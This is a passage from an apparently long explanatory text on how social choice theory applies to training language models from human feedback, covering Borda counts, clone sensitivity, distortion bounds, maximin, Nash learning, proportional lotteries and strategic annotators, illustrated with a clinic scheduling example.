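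Many developers first reduce the answers on each pair to a majority vote and train only on the winner. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. C wins two contests, A one and B none, so C comes first. However, a majority of 51 to 49 then counts as much as a unanimous vote. When the majorities form a clear ranking, no set of scores is best, because moving the scores further apart always reduces the loss. The size of the gaps then depends on technical choices, such as when the developer stops training.

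In the clinic example, x (shortest average wait), y (evening hours) and z (home visits) each get 3 Borda points and win one majority contest, so they tie under both scoring methods.

### From scores to behaviour

The developer next trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the *base model* it started as. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of a response is proportional to

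(its probability under the base model) × e^(s·r),

where s is larger when the penalty is weaker. Equal scores multiply every probability by the same factor, so training on the clinic's comparisons leaves the base model unchanged. If the model recommended x 60 per cent of the time before anyone asked the patients, it still does so afterwards.

Unequal scores can greatly change what the trained model picks. Suppose most annotators prefer C and the base model gives A, B and C equal probability. With s = 1, the trained model picks A 51 per cent of the time and C 38 per cent. With s = 10, it picks A 95 per cent of the time.

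Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that do reasonably well against many others. This can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes. Critics object that the Borda count also rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Near-duplicate responses

Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling from a language model, which may give the same answer in several wordings. The Borda count is sensitive to such copies. The table shows what happens when the clinic adds a near-copy of x to its list.

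| Policies on the list | x | Copy of x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z only | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| With a copy that everyone ranks just below x | **6** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| With a copy that nobody can tell from x | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | **5** |

In the second row, x comes first only because it beats its copy in all three groups. The reward model gives x 0.53 and the copy −0.53, so two almost identical policies get the best and worst scores.

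In the third row, patients choose at random between x and its copy. Now z wins, because two of the three groups prefer z to x and that preference counts twice. A copy of y would have made x win, and a copy of z would have made y win. The clinic's choice would depend on which policy someone happened to write down twice.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard RLHF has this weakness and proposed giving crowded responses less weight. The weight w(a) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to a than to any other candidate. Training then minimises

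Σ w(a) w(b) p(a, b) log(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)²,

where the last part discourages large scores. If x, y and z each represent a third of the space, x and its copy get weights of 1/6 each, and the case in the third row becomes a tie again.

The weights only partly correct the second row. They make the scores of y and z equal again, but if λ is negligible, x still scores 0.34 and its copy −0.34. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that preferences change gradually as a response changes, so annotators split almost evenly between near-copies.

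The developer also has to decide which responses count as close. A measure based on wording might rate "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as near-copies, and the weighting would then treat a dangerous error as a variant of the correct answer.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers a to b, then a has a higher Borda count, so a reward model that can give each response any score respects the Pareto principle. Real reward models can't, because they calculate every score with the same parameters, and changing a parameter to correct one score changes others too. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

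*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with only one annotator. Suppose she judges responses by thoroughness and warmth, and cares twice as much about warmth.

| Response | Thoroughness | Warmth | Her utility (0.5 and 1) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

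The annotator ranks the responses A, C, B. If the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, the loss is smallest with a weight of almost 1 on thoroughness and about 0.06 on warmth, which puts C below B. To rank C above B, the model would have to give warmth the larger weight. This would shrink A's lead over both other responses, which would add more loss than ranking C above B would remove, because B and C are nearly the same.

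When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score difference in either direction increases the loss for some of them. This limits the size of the weights, so an explicit limit is unnecessary.

A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with suitable limits on their parameters. But their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any particular list of responses, a flexible enough model could score each one freely and would respect unanimity.

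Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule adapted to such reward models, while Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. The example is far from this ideal, because the difference between A and B is about seven times the difference between C and B. The guarantee extends to pairs that no annotator has compared, but even with ideal data, the reward model can contradict a clear majority ranking. Nobody can collect perfectly even comparisons of real text, so the theorem is mainly a reason to test whether more balanced data reduce such errors.

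When a developer combines a few standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the model could reward a response that is worse by every standard. This failure is less worrying when the developer combines the preferences of hundreds of annotators, because they will rarely all agree about a contested answer.

### Comparisons that hide the strength of preferences

Even a reward model without these faults would have no reliable information about total utility. Suppose group 1's utility for x in the clinic were 8 instead of 20. All the rankings would stay the same, but x's total would fall from 26 to 14, below y's 17.

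Random errors in people's answers reveal something about strength, since people hesitate more between options they value almost equally. If one person answered the same question many times, the Bradley–Terry model could recover the difference between her two utilities. But this information can disappear when developers pool answers from different people. Consider three populations that compare evening hours with a shorter wait:

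| Population | Share choosing evening hours | Average gain from evening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| A fifth choose evening hours 90% of the time, the rest 40% | 50% | 0.12 |
| A fifth choose evening hours 10% of the time, the rest 60% | 50% | −0.12 |

In the second population, a fifth of the people gain log 9, or 2.20, from evening hours, and the rest lose log 1.5, or 0.41. In the third, a fifth lose 2.20 and the rest gain 0.41. Average utility therefore favours evening hours in the second population and a shorter wait in the third, but the pooled answers are identical, so collecting more of them would not reveal the difference.

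These utilities also depend on the assumption that everyone chooses equally carefully, since answers alone can't separate a strong preference from a careful choice.

### How much utility a rule can lose

*Distortion* measures the damage from this missing information as the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates it for RLHF, assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that an annotator prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). A higher β means that people more reliably choose what they like better.

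If each annotator makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

To see why, take β = 5. Suppose about 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others, while everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. Each response then wins half the time in every pair, so the comparisons don't show which one is special. The special response gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others give 0.08. Any rule based on these comparisons amounts to a guess, which will usually give 0.08, when the best achievable is about 2.5 times that.

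RLHF has a distortion of at most D² when the developer doesn't limit how far the model may move from the base model.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because people who always choose the option they prefer reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the best possible. Nash learning from human feedback, which the next section explains, achieves the best possible distortion.

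The bound for RLHF no longer holds when the model has to stay close to the base model, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 999 in 1,000 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 1 in 1,000 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Suppose also that c appears in the training data 2,000 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often because of the one person in 1,000 who loves it, so b scores higher than a. This does harm when the base model almost never produces c and training has to stay close to that model, because the realistic choice is then between a and b. RLHF picks b, which gives about a hundredth of the average utility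 of a.

This case requires a huge mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), focus on the mismatch and study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In their subtitle, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. A developer can reduce the risk by having annotators compare responses that the current model produces.

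The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model may be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The scores depend on which models are compared with each other, so they are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

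Distortion also relies on comparisons between people that a developer using Sen's framework would have to defend. Average utility is meaningful only if gains are comparable between people, and a ratio of averages also needs a meaningful zero. Adding half a point to every utility in the example with β = 5 would leave all the gains and losses unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.2. The bounds are a good warning about what pooled comparisons leave out, but they don't measure how much worse off a chatbot's users are.

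### Asking annotators for more

Collecting more comparisons from each annotator helps only if the developer keeps track of who gave which answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound applies to any rule that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other by majority, however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count is one such rule, so extra answers don't let standard RLHF escape the bound.

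A developer who links each person's answers can learn more. Suppose each person in the three populations above answers the question about evening hours twice, independently. The two answers match 50 per cent of the time among indifferent people and 58 per cent of the time in each of the other two populations. The higher rate shows that some people have strong preferences, but not which option they prefer. A third answer shows that too. If the strong minority wants evening hours, 19.7 per cent of people choose evening hours all three times and 17.3 per cent choose a shorter wait all three times. If the minority wants a shorter wait, these figures are reversed.

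Repeating a question would not work this well, because people remember their answers. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies that instead use a model of how preferences about different responses are related. Under the model's assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. A developer could then optimise the sum, the Nash product or another rule. With only one comparison per annotator, a developer could not distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences.

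Another study gets a similar result by asking annotators to pick the best of three responses. Each answer shows that the same person prefers one response to two others, which separate comparisons by different people would not show. Other researchers use response times, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. This requires no extra effort from annotators, but they may also answer slowly because the text is long or because they were interrupted.

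Sen's framework needs a record of which answers came from the same annotator even more than it needs extra data, because a social welfare functional takes a separate utility function for each person. When a developer pools comparisons without this record, the data can show that a third of annotators prefer y to x, but not whether the same people lose on other questions. The developer then can't identify the worst-off person, as maximin requires, or give extra weight to people with more at stake. Linking each annotator's answers makes these rules possible, though the developer still has to justify any comparison between one annotator's utilities and another's. The record can use codes instead of real names.

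### Whose answers change the model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that the pooling in RLHF gives each person, on average, the utility she would get if the system answered every question by picking an annotator at random and copying that annotator's choice. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the trained system faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did.

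In the clinic, if a patient picked at random decides each pair, x has a two-thirds chance of beating y, as does y of beating z and z of beating x. Compared with a coin toss, group 1 gains 13/6 points on the first pair and 4/6 on the second, and loses 17/6 on the third. The total is zero for group 1 and for every other group. The patients' answers cancel out, even though group 1 has far more at stake than group 3.

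Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate what happens if the developer gives one annotator's answer to one question slightly more weight. The effect on total utility is

(annotator's probability − model's probability) × sensitivity.

Both probabilities are for choosing the same option, and the sensitivity measures how much total utility would change if the model became more likely to choose that option on that question. Giving an annotator more weight therefore raises total utility when she disagrees with the model in a direction that benefits people overall.

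Giving an answer slightly more weight can raise or lower total utility. Under RLHF, these effects average out to zero across the training data, but some answers should have more weight and others less. The weights maximise total utility only if the effect is zero for every answer, since otherwise the developer could raise total utility by changing them. With a separate weight for each annotator on each question, RLHF can reproduce any weighted sum of the annotators' utilities. If every annotator must have equal weight, at most one set of preferences can match the pooled answers exactly, whatever mix of questions the developer uses.

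Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 text features to estimate the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses. In their simulations, both RLHF and maximising total utility left some annotators worse off than if the system had chosen between responses at random. Setting a minimum utility for every annotator prevented this but lowered average utility, mostly because a small number of annotators had preferences that were hard to satisfy without lowering the utility of others.

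Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each annotator's effect on every other annotator twice, from two random halves of the data, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. These estimates are too unreliable for a developer to use in deciding which annotators to drop. The correlation was 0.90 in a study of kidney allocation, where people had made about 480 comparisons each instead of 57.

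## Training a model on a rule chosen openly

Developers who don't want to combine preferences with the Borda count can choose another rule and train the model on that. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, argues that they should make the rule explicit and choose it for its properties. Researchers have built training methods around several such rules. These methods need different data and assume different comparisons between people, though the papers rarely discuss those comparisons.

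### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of annotators and cite Sen for the principle. They fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the base model),

where β sets the strength of the usual penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

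The algorithm needs a record of which answers came from the same annotator, but not of which group each annotator belongs to. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her answers, refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right group. However, the algorithm was given the number of groups in advance, and GPT-4 simulated both groups from written instructions, whereas real annotators are unlikely to divide so neatly.

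A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices poorly. When the two groups were equal in size, the model was right 67 per cent of the time for one and 70 per cent for the other. When one group was ten times as large, the model was right 72 per cent of the time for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged from each group's point of view whether the trained model's answers were better than the original's. The table shows the results, averaged over three pairs of groups.

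| Training method | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, A ten times as large as B | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Compared with the first row, maximin raised the minority's win rate by 12 points. The majority lost nothing on average, and at most about one point in any single comparison. But the second row is probably the fairer comparison, because the grouping experiment used equal groups. Compared with that row, group B gained only 4 points. The test had 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

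The majority may also have lost little because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can be both positive and short.

The clinic's groups have a real conflict, so maximin reduces the total reward more there. A trained model can choose at random, and the method uses each group's average reward. Without the penalty, the model would therefore pick x (shortest average wait) 5 per cent of the time, y (evening hours) 26 per cent and z (home visits) 69 per cent. Every group then gets 4.9 on average, for a total of 14.7. The worst-off group would get only 3 if the model always chose z, but the total would be 26 if it always chose x.

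Maximin requires utility levels that can be compared across groups, and comparisons of responses can't supply them. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well. But that change can alter which group counts as worst off, just as adding 10 to groups 2 and 3 made maximin switch from z to x in the clinic example. A developer could fix the levels by setting each group's average score under the base model to zero. The method would then protect the group that had gained least from training, which may not be the group that is worst off.

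Even those gains are hard to compare between groups, because a group whose members answer consistently gets larger score differences than one whose members hesitate or disagree. A group's average can also be high even when one of its members is badly served.

Maura Rivero proposes a less drastic correction for combining scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Before adding the scores, the developer transforms them so that falling below a threshold lowers the total sharply and gains above it add less and less. In his experiments, this made models less harmful without making them less helpful. A developer could transform groups' scores in the same way, but would have to justify treating the threshold as the same level of well-being for every group.

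### A game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback does without a score for each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then set up a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and each tries to give the answer people prefer. The objective is to find the policy π that solves

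max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers π's response to that of a rival policy π′. The solution is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Both players using it is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither could do better by changing policy alone.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this solution is also a voting rule called a *maximal lottery*. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that no other alternative or lottery beats it on average, measured by majority margin. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

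No policy does that in the clinic. A model that always recommended x would lose to one that recommended z, by two groups to one. Suppose instead that a model recommends each policy a third of the time. Against a rival that always recommends x, it ties when it picks x, wins by two to one when it picks z, and loses by two to one when it picks y. The win and the loss cancel out, and the same is true against a rival that always recommends y or z, so no rival has an advantage.

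A model that trains only against its latest version can cycle without reaching the equilibrium. The best reply to x is z, to z is y, and to y is x. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that it converges when the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately, which is simpler than adjusting a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play with more realistic models and adds a step to stabilize training.

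Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Nash-MD's summaries beat those of standard RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons when the starting model had a weight of one eighth in the blend. Pure self-play won 48.9 per cent of its comparisons with RLHF, and training only against the starting model won 14.8 per cent. Munos and colleagues caution that these results don't establish that Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference. The results also don't measure how well a method handles disagreement between people, because there was only one judge.

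*Jackpot!* tests training on conflicting preferences, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 artificial comparisons of red, green and blue. When preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method trained the model to name each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF trained it to name green every time, although green had no more support than the others. In a second population, 40 per cent ranked the colours red, green, blue and 60 per cent blue, red, green. RLHF nearly always produced red, the Borda winner, while the lottery method nearly always produced blue, the majority's favourite. These results match the theory, but choosing between three words is far simpler than writing a long answer.

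Nash learning needs only pooled comparisons and doesn't require comparing utility between people. It also has a claim to escape Arrow's theorem, because Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Their result assumes that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. The escape therefore depends on ignoring the strength of people's preferences, which is information Sen wanted to include.

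### When choosing at random is fair

The table shows what the clinic's groups can expect from a fixed choice of x and from the two lotteries.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 20 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Maximal lottery (one third each) | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 18.7 |
| Maximin lottery | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 14.7 |

If the clinic has only rankings, the maximal lottery is easy to defend because its equal chances treat all three groups alike, unlike a reward model that happens to settle on x. The lottery also achieves the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from pooled comparisons.

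The lottery is harder to defend once the clinic knows the utilities. Compared with always choosing x, group 1 loses 10 points on average, group 2 gains 3.3, and group 3 loses a little. The lottery would give the same probabilities if group 1 valued x at 200. Someone who thinks group 2's low utility under x justifies these losses should say so and choose a rule that takes utility levels into account, because the maximal lottery helps group 2 here only as a result of these particular rankings.

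How often the system draws also matters. A chatbot that draws again for each conversation gives every view some exposure over time. If a clinic draws once and keeps the timetable for a year, one group gets its last choice all year, so taking turns would be fairer.

Choosing answers at random is wrong for questions of fact. If annotators disagree about the safe dose of a drug, a lottery would give some patients the wrong dose. Even on matters of taste, a user who asks the same question twice may get contradictory advice and reasonably conclude that the system is unreliable. The list of candidate responses can also affect the odds. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding an exact copy of a response does no harm, but adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

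### Giving each opinion its share

A maximal lottery can also change abruptly with the size of the groups. Suppose groups 2 and 3 are equal in size and group 1 grows.

| Group 1's share of patients | Standard RLHF, no penalty | Maximal lottery (x, y, z) | Proportional lottery (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | x | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 49% | x | 49%, 2%, 49% | 49%, 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 51% | x | 100%, 0%, 0% | 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% |

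When group 1 passes half, the maximal lottery gives all the probability to that group's favourite policy. A rule that respects majorities must do this, but it leaves 49 per cent of patients with no chance of getting their favourite policy. The last column instead gives each policy a probability equal to the share of patients who like it best, which is equivalent to picking a patient at random and following her first choice.

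Most training data don't record first choices, so Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate them from pooled comparisons. Everyone whose favourite is x must prefer x to each rival. The share of people who like x best therefore can't exceed x's lowest share in any comparison. If we call this limit u, the method gives each response a probability of

u / (sum of u over all responses).

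If group 1 has 51 per cent of the patients, x gets 75.5 per cent support against y but only 51 per cent against z, so its limit is 51 per cent. The limits for y and z are 24.5 per cent each, which brings the total to 100 per cent, and the method recovers the first choices exactly.

The method uses only pooled comparisons, so it can't always give each policy a share equal to the fraction of patients who like it best. Suppose half the patients rank the policies x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every comparison is an even split, so the method gives each policy a third, although nobody likes y best. The comparisons would be the same if half the patients ranked the policies y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, but then nobody would like x best. Kim and colleagues prove that with M policies, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every policy more than 2/M of its proportional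 share. That limit is two thirds with three policies and a tenth with 20.

Results can be better than the guarantee. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share on average. RLHF and Nash learning each gave no share to at least one film that had supporters. However, the proportional method's recommendations were less popular overall. People preferred the recommended film to one picked at random 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under RLHF and 77 per cent under Nash learning. No rule can fully respect both proportional shares and the majority's choice, so Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that lets developers move gradually between them.

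Language models were harder to train this way. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on artificial preferences about colours. Even at the most proportional setting, one colour received only 9 per cent of its proper share. On a larger set of 52,000 prompts, with annotators simulated by GPT-4.1, the worst-served group received 50 per cent of its share when groups differed over style, compared with 38 per cent under a standard method that trains the language model directly on comparisons. When groups differed over the level of expertise they wanted, the figures for the two methods were 14 and 13 per cent.

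Like Nash learning, the proportional method counts people without comparing how much they gain or lose. It also ignores everything below a person's first choice, so it can pass over a compromise that everyone would accept. And some opinions shouldn't get a proportional share. If 5 per cent of annotators want a chatbot to recommend a fake cancer cure, a proportional model would recommend it to about one patient in 20. A developer would have to exclude such answers before calculating the shares.

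### Predicting how far people disagree

Another approach gives each response a score but also predicts how much people's scores vary. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call this *distributional preference learning*. For example, a reward model might give two answers the same average score of 3, but predict that everyone would score the first close to 3, while some people would score the second near 10 and others near −4.

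This variation can be estimated from the comparisons because a divisive response has less one-sided results. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and one response scores 2 points higher on average than its rival. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the better response wins 92 per cent of comparisons. If the better response's standard deviation is 3 and its rival's is still 1, it wins only 74 per cent. A response that beats weak rivals less often than expected, and strong rivals more often, is probably divisive.

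The developer still has to choose how to rank responses using the predicted scores. Ranking them by their average scores follows the utilitarian sum. Ranking them by a low point in the predicted range is closer to maximin, since it penalises answers that some people would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this second ranking on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it made a chatbot less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training.

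The averages require gains to be comparable between people, and the cautious ranking requires levels to be comparable. The predicted variation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The predictions also don't show which users are unhappy. Suppose half the users like response A and half like response B. If the two halves are different people, alternating between A and B gives everyone a response they like some of the time, but if they are the same people, the remaining users never get one. Both populations can produce an even split between A and B, so a developer who wants to protect individuals still needs to track which answers came from the same person.

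### Separate models and personal settings

If each group in the clinic could have its own favourite policy, their utilities would be 20, 8 and 6. The total of 34, the product and the lowest utility would all be higher than under any single policy. This arrangement would therefore be best under the sum, the Nash product and maximin, and nobody would need to compare utilities between groups to choose it. The clinic can't do this because its patients share one appointment book, but a chatbot can often follow a different policy for each group.

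The groups in the Tulu2-7B experiment disagreed about matters such as style, which users could choose for themselves. If an algorithm can work out which annotators prefer which style, a developer could use that information to serve each group separately. Maximin is more useful when everyone must receive the same answer or when the system can't tell which group a user belongs to.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to train for different users. A developer can group annotators by demographics or by their answers and fit a reward model to each group. A developer can also fit a small set of reward models without grouping annotators, choosing models whose combined votes match the observed comparisons. In the clinic, three equally weighted reward models would reproduce the two-to-one majorities, which no single Bradley–Terry score can. The only mixture of rankings that fits those majorities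 is the three groups' rankings in equal numbers. With two-to-one majorities, people agree with two of the three majority preferences on average. No ranking agrees with more than two, so everyone must hold a ranking that agrees with exactly two, and only the three groups' rankings do.

A system with several reward models can show users a range of answers, choose the model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random. It could also use the models to draft a statement that people with different views can accept. Random selection has the problems of lotteries. Showing several answers lets users decide but gives them more to read.

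Full personalisation estimates a separate reward function for each user. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a whole model, so the usual method learns a small number of common tastes from everyone and then estimates how strongly each user shares them. A few comparisons may be enough to show that someone likes short, informal replies. The estimate will be poor for a person whose tastes resemble nobody else's, so personalisation can fail the same unusual users as a single reward model does.

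Personalisation also gives individuals control over matters that are rightly theirs, but it can narrow what they learn. A chatbot that adapts to a user's political views may keep confirming them. Halpern and colleagues report calls for limits on personalisation.

### From experiments to released models

None of these experiments shows that a company uses a stated aggregation rule in a released chatbot. The tests of maximin, maximal lotteries and proportional training used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the annotators were simulated. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash learning and worked on *Jackpot!*, so at least one large developer has the expertise to use these methods, but their papers are not evidence of how the company trains its products.

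Practical demands may discourage developers from adopting these methods. Kim and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than training directly on comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and records of which answers came from the same annotator. Developers would also have to accept lower average approval in return for proportional shares, and companies that compete on leaderboards have little reason to do that.

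Outsiders can't easily work out the rule from a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose someone asks a model the same contested question 1,000 times and gets three answers in equal numbers. The model may have learned a maximal lottery, but training may also have scored all three answers equally and left the base model's probabilities unchanged. To tell which happened, outsiders would need the developer to publish the training objective and how it grouped and weighted annotators.

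## Guarding against strategic answers

When a developer publishes its aggregation rule, outsiders can check it, but respondents can also work out which answers will get them the result they want. The clinic's calculations so far assume that everyone answers honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use everyone's ranking to pick one winner without chance. If at least three alternatives can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships.

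Satterthwaite also connected this result to Arrow's. Any strategyproof voting rule yields a ranking rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, and such a ranking rule must have a dictator. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the main link. If the collective order of x and z depends on where people rank y, somebody may be able to change that order by misreporting where they rank y.

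The theorem means that under any other rule, someone in some profile can gain by lying, but not that lying always helps. With just two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof.

### Lies that pay in the clinic

With honest rankings, x (shortest average wait), y (evening hours) and z (home visits) tie at 3 Borda points each. If the clinic breaks the tie by drawing lots, group 3 can expect (5 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 4.33. If all its members instead rank x above z, although they prefer z, x gets 4 points, y gets 3 and z gets 2, so x wins and group 3 gets 5. Group 2 drops from an expected 4.33 to 1 and can't prevent it, because it already ranks x last.

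If the clinic always broke ties in favour of x, group 3 would have no reason to lie, but group 2 could then get z instead of x by ranking z first. A maximal lottery doesn't help either, because once group 3 puts x first, x beats both other policies by a majority and the lottery always picks it.

Under the utilitarian sum, honest answers give x 26 points and z 13. If group 3 reports 20 for z instead of 6, z wins by 27 to 26. Group 3's true score rises from 5 to 6, while the true total falls from 26 to 13. Maximin and the Nash product are just as easy to manipulate.

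| Rule | Honest result | Lie | New result | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, ties broken at random | Three-way tie | Group 3 ranks x above z | x | 4.33 → 5 |
| Sum | x | Group 3 reports 20 for z | z | 5 → 6 |
| Sum | x | Group 2 reports 18 for y | y | 1 → 8 |
| Maximin | z | Group 1 reports 0 for y and z | x | 3 → 20 |
| Nash product, benchmark at zero | y | Group 3 reports 10 for z | z | 2 → 6 |

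A drawback of Sen's approach is that a rule that uses more information gives people more to exaggerate. A group can rank three policies in only six ways, and under Borda with random tie-breaking, only group 3 gains by lying on its own. If groups report utilities instead, they can pick any numbers, and when the rule adds up the utilities, groups 2 and 3 can each gain by lying on their own.

Limiting the scale to 0–20 stops people from giving ever larger numbers, but they can still exaggerate within it. If each group gives its favourite policy 20 and the others 0, every policy totals 20. The policies then tie, and the clinic can't tell that group 1 has far more at stake than group 3.

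Partial comparability offers some protection. If every group answers honestly, x ranks above z for all weights between 0.8 and 1.25. If group 3 falsely reports 20 for z, x ranks higher under some of these weights and z under others, so the two policies are left unranked. To put z above x for every combination of weights, group 3 would have to exaggerate more and report at least 29, which the rule does not prevent.

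### Strategic annotators and the median

Annotators can steer a reward model in much the same way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators who each care about a different feature of a response, such as thoroughness or warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on warmth. A developer who maximises total utility picks A, by 1 to 0.75.

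Suppose the annotator who cares about thoroughness pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, by marking warmer responses as worse. Her reported utility for A falls to 0, so B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her actual utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls to 0.

In the worst case, a single annotator who disagrees with everyone else can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof either.

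They also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of annotators. For example, suppose 100 annotators each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value a compromise answer at 0.99. Copying a randomly chosen annotator's favourite is strategyproof, but gives an average utility of only 0.01.

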